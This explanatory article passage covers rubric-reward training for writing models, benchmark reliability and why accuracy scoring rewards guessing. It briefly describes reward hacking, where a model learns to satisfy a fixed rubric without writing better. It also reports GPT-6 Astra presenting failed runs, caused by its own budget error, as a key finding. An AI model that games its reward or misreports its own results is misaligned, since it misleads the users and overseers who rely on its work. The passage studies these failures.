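Rubric training brought the small model slightly above GPT-5 on medical conversations but left it far behind on creative writing. This is plausible because doctors can list much of what a good medical answer should contain, while the quality of a story is harder to capture in a list. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the model was trained on the same kind of grading used in the test. Results also depend heavily on how well the criteria are written. When Li and colleagues kept the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the original rubrics with their own, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

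### When a model outgrows its rubric

A model trained long enough on a fixed rubric can learn to satisfy the criteria without writing any better, a form of reward hacking. With the toast rubric, it could put the same stock anecdote into every speech. Motwani and colleagues saw the general pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The rubric reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the share of stories that a stronger judge, GPT-5.2, preferred to the original model's fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

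Their remedy changes both the judge's task and the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories in a group on one criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the training program adds a criterion, which gets half the total weight while the earlier ones share the rest. With three criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Comparing stories also leaves room for improvement however good they become, because some story in the group always loses.

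A model can learn from its own judgement. Motwani and colleagues first showed that it is easier for the model to recognise a better story than to write one. When the model picked the best of several of its own attempts, GPT-5.2 judged the pick better than a typical attempt more than half the time, and more often as the number of attempts grew.

After the full training, people preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 was the judge, the new model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. The new model also kept more of the original's variety. But on another writing test the two trained models scored 80.9 and 80.3, so the advantage depends heavily on how it is measured. The experiment changed both the comparisons and the schedule of criteria, and these figures don't show how much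 each contributed.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a rubric criterion when every attempt in a group gets full marks on it, and keeps the other criteria. A criterion that every attempt meets adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels out of the advantages, like a maths problem that every attempt solves. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, compares the current attempts and writes the replacements, each of which rewards a quality or penalises a flaw that it has found.

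Researchers trained a model with four billion parameters to write video scripts and scored the scripts out of 100, averaging the scores over three types of video.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.7 |
| Imitating existing scripts | 44.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacement criteria that reward qualities | 74.0 |
| Replacement criteria that penalise flaws | 75.8 |

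Imitation made the model worse, which shows that a single example can be a poor label when many scripts would do. The fixed rubric accounts for most of the gain over the original model, and revising it added as much as 3.8 points. But two earlier revision methods, which Tian and colleagues adapted to this task, scored below fixed rubrics, possibly because they also discarded criteria that were still useful.

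Targeting flaws may work better because people and models can often agree on what is wrong with a script, such as a character who knows something she hasn't been told, without agreeing on the ideal script. The model can then fix the flaw in its own way. GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and also graded the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly. This is less likely to explain all of the improvement, because people who compared the scripts without knowing their source also preferred the trained model's.

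Other methods generate new criteria for every comparison. In the system by Jia and colleagues, a judge lists how two answers differ, then creates criteria for those differences and scores each from −2 to 2. A general guideline, which people can read and edit, controls what kinds of criteria the judge may create. Separate programs check anything with a definite answer, such as a word limit.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, combine checks and opinions in a fixed order to train a model that builds small web applications. An application with an invalid format or faulty code gets a reward of 0, and one that would fail when run gets 0.1, however attractive its design. Only a working application reaches the rubric, where its reward is

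0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − penalties).

An application with penalties of 0.25 for missing features, for example, gets 0.8. Because the checks come first, a lenient judge can't make up for the points an application loses by not working. This training raised the share of applications that passed the main test by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25%.

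## What tests of released models show about reliability

People use trained models for work that a program can check, such as a web application, and for work that a person has to judge, such as a wedding toast. Tests of released models measure how well the models do on each kind of work and how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

### Mathematics that a program can check

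FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite final answer, so a program can check the model's answer against it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, and answer keys can be wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a revised version of FrontierMath in June. Epoch's audit had corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose after the corrections, so the old version had probably marked many right answers wrong. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

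Computer-checked proofs are stricter. In a language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program rejects the proof if any step fails. In November 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) described a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's newest model had written in 30 hours. People can rely on the result without trusting the model or following its argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match Fermat's theorem, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

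A checker also makes an unreliable model more useful. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 10% of its attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%, and a checker can identify the valid one. Without a checker, a random pick from the 50 is valid only 10% of the time. A person choosing among 50 toasts would probably do better than a random pick, but would have no way to confirm the choice.

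### Office work graded by hand

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work that have no automatic checker, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. People graded the results by hand against a rubric of what Epoch expects from its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

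Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round, both averaging 65%. They caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the remaining items may be the hardest. A manager would have rejected or returned every piece of this work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives results, published in November, for six newer models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

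A 17-point difference is hard to attribute to one unlucky task, because losing 50 points on one of 11 tasks lowers a model's average by only 4.5 points. But the order of the two models may depend on which tasks are used. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall despite its weak software engineering.

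A combined index can hide differences of this kind. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the Epoch index by subject for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). A user who mostly wanted help with programming would have picked the wrong model based on the overall score.

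The models' mistakes on research tasks were mainly errors of judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. In the first round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A program would have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the percentage was right.

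The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A user therefore can't rely on a model's judgment that its own draft is good, and the model may choose that draft over a colleague's better one.

### Other explanations for the contrast

A score of 97.6% in mathematics and no acceptable pieces of office work can't be compared directly, because the two tests use different standards. The FrontierMath score is the share of problems a model solves, while Epoch judges whether one piece of work meets every requirement. A model that met each of 20 independent requirements with a probability of 97.6% would meet all of them only 62% of the time. The gap between the two results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models are reliable only where a program can check them.

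Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the result, because a test that drops the tasks models can do will contain only tasks they fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Length could matter too, since longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much longer than a short research article. The proof checker catches each mistake as it occurs, whereas a bad decision early in an article can spoil everything after it.

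Models may also lack context that employees take for granted, such as what readers already know. But even when Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, it produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The model had the context, at least in the form of examples, but failed to identify what mattered in them.

Some work remains hard even when its result is easy to measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The models could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time on experiments. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique. This early version of the test used only one technique for comparison, but it suggests that being able to measure progress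 doesn't help much if the model has no idea worth testing.

Other failures may come from the type of file a model has to produce. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for freelance projects that include architecture, animation and audio. People compared each result with a professional's and judged whether a paying client would accept it. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects. A model that handles 3D files badly would fail many of these projects even with excellent taste. The best result when the test first appeared was 2.5%, so these figures may soon be out of date.

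The best evidence that checkability matters is a comparison within Epoch's own test, which used the same graders and standard throughout. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Training with verifiable rewards could explain this, since it gives models far more practice on clearly defined tasks. Those tasks may also be easier to understand.

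### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many questions have a right answer that the user can't easily look up, so it matters whether the model admits when it doesn't know. The theorem about invalid output concerned pretrained models. In the second half of their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ask why errors remain after post-training, and they blame the way developers score models.

When answers are scored by accuracy, "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. A developer who compares two versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses more.

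An error penalty changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If the model's probability of being right is p, a guess scores on average

p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | Average score of a guess at 60% | Better choice |
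|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 | Decline |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 | Decline |

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the step of stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust to it, guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and declining to answer when the penalty is high.

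Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, might give any credit for "I don't know". In WildBench, model judges grade answers to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, answers that don't help the user get 3 or 4, while fair answers with problems such as hallucinations get 5 or 6. So even in this test of open-ended conversation, a model could score higher by inventing something than by admitting ignorance.

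### Two answers instead of one

To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first; otherwise it said "I don't know".

Each pair in the table gives the figure without the method, then with it. The middle columns are for the ordinary test, which mentions no penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1. The last column gives the average score when the question stated that penalty.

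| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the method raised every score. When the model was told that errors carried no penalty, accuracy rose slightly, because the model then chose the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer.

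Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the method, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. With one exception, they declined more often as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated how often they were right.

A second comparison shows that accuracy can understate the knowledge of a model that often declines to answer. On the ordinary test, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it answered 20.8% incorrectly and declined the rest. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its extra guesses added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones for every 100 questions, so most of the questions it had declined were ones it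 would have answered incorrectly.

These experiments show that how answers are scored determines which version of a model looks better. They don't show that models would hallucinate less if benchmarks changed, because nobody retrained a model. People also seldom state a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that behaves well when the penalty is stated might still guess in ordinary conversation.

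### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 private questions, and models have to answer them in their own words without searching the web. The firm reports accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate, which is

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

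The rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. When Astra didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and declined to answer the other 41%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For three of these models, the published scores can be used to calculate how many of every 100 questions each got right and wrong. Carbon answered 58 correctly, and the 11% rate applies to the other 42, which gives about 5 wrong answers. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 is an estimate that assumes its overall score of 48 equals right answers minus wrong ones,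 as is true of the other two models to within a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

The last column is the most useful for someone who has just received an answer. About one in five of Opus 5.5's answers on this test was wrong, compared with one in 24 of Argon's. Opus 5.5 also answered many more questions correctly, so which model is best depends on the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Opus 5.5 ranks first. At a penalty of 1, Carbon ranks first with about 53 points, followed by Opus 5.5 with 48 and Argon with 46. At a penalty of 9, Argon ranks first with 29 points, followed by Carbon with 16 and Opus 5.5 with −91.

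A model's guessing rate can rise while its wrong answers become less common, because the rate covers only the questions it can't answer correctly. The rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If accuracy had risen from 60% to 70% at the same time, wrong answers would have fallen from 20 to about 18 in every 100 questions.

The models with the most knowledge aren't necessarily the best at recognising when they lack an answer. In OpenAI's article for general readers, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can decline, but a model with some has to judge whether it has enough to answer. In November GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but when it lacked the answer, it guessed more than half the time.

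Some rankings now penalise guessing. In Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the main index and the guessing rate for 5%. If Carbon guessed on one more question in every 100, right guesses would raise its index score by about 0.087 points and wrong ones would lower it by about 0.119. Guessing would therefore raise its expected score only if each guess had at least a 58% chance of being right. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge in which declining to answer earns no points.

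These rates don't apply directly to everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that models found too easy, and many assistants can search the web when they lack a fact. But personal experience tends to understate hallucination, because users don't notice a plausible falsehood unless they check it. Mollick (2026), who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of such models are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. That may be true of his own work with Fable 5.2, but his experience may understate the problem too.

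### Faults that a high score hides

A test can detect a fault only if its answer key doesn't contain the same fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the people who wrote the key got 50 of them wrong because they believed popular misconceptions. A model that learned the same misconceptions from the web but answers the other 950 questions correctly would score 100%, while a model that answers all 1,000 truthfully would score 95%.

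Errors in the answer key that a model doesn't share lower its score instead of raising it, which is why FrontierMath scores rose after Epoch's corrections. People could notice those errors because a strong model kept disagreeing with the key. When a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it is marked correct, so the score gives no reason to check the answer. Northcutt and colleagues found such agreement in tests on photographs, where larger networks were better than smaller ones at reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

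Few benchmarks come with evidence that their answer keys are correct. Mantell and Stewart report that in its latest round of reviews, Epoch verified one of eight benchmarks, found three flawed, and couldn't judge the other four because they provided too little information.

An average score can hide a fault even when the answer key is perfect. If 5 of 1,000 test questions concern a particular medicine, a model that is always wrong about that medicine can still score 99.5%, the same as a model that makes five unrelated mistakes. Everyone who asks the first model about the medicine gets a wrong answer, while the second model's errors are spread over many users.

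Asking the same model again doesn't reveal a consistent fault either. The SimpleQA method worked because invented answers tend to vary. A misconception the model has learned will usually appear in both answers, so the model will judge them consistent. Many of the 9–20% of answers that stayed wrong in that experiment may have been such misconceptions.

### What users can do

Users can check some parts of an open-ended answer, for instance by running the code behind a chart or opening the sources a summary cites. Starting from the raw results is safer than starting from the model's account of them, as GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows.

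When asking for facts that are hard to check, users can state the penalty for a mistake. An instruction such as "a wrong answer loses three points and 'I don't know' loses none, so answer only if you are more than 75% sure" puts the open rubric into an ordinary prompt. The SimpleQA results suggest that this will make most models decline to answer more often, though not often enough.

Comparing answers from different models can reveal that one is invented. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered a statistical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A user could tell from the disagreement alone that at least two were wrong. All three were, since the letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

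Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because different models can make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test of whether models followed a company's policies. When two models from different developers both failed a task, they made at least one of the same errors 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells services to AI developers and designed the test, but the result fits the earlier finding that model judges repeat each other's mistakes.

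Shared errors can make agreement between models much less reliable for a user. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If they never give the same wrong answer, every answer they agree on is right. If they give the same wrong answer to 10 questions, at least 11% of the answers they agree on are wrong. A source is independent of a model if its errors would have a different cause. Examples include official registers, original documents and measurements. A web page may not be independent, because its author could have copied the claim from a chatbot, or the chatbot could have learned it from that page.

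Asking a political question in more than one language can help, since Waight and colleagues found that a model's answers about a government can differ by language. A clear difference is a reason to look for other sources, but matching answers may still be slanted.

A quality score for writing is an opinion, even when it is a precise number. To decide whether to rely on one, a user needs to know who or what graded the text, which criteria were used, and whether the grader came from the same family as the model that wrote it. For choosing between two good wedding toasts, the opinion of one person who knows the couple is probably more useful than the score.
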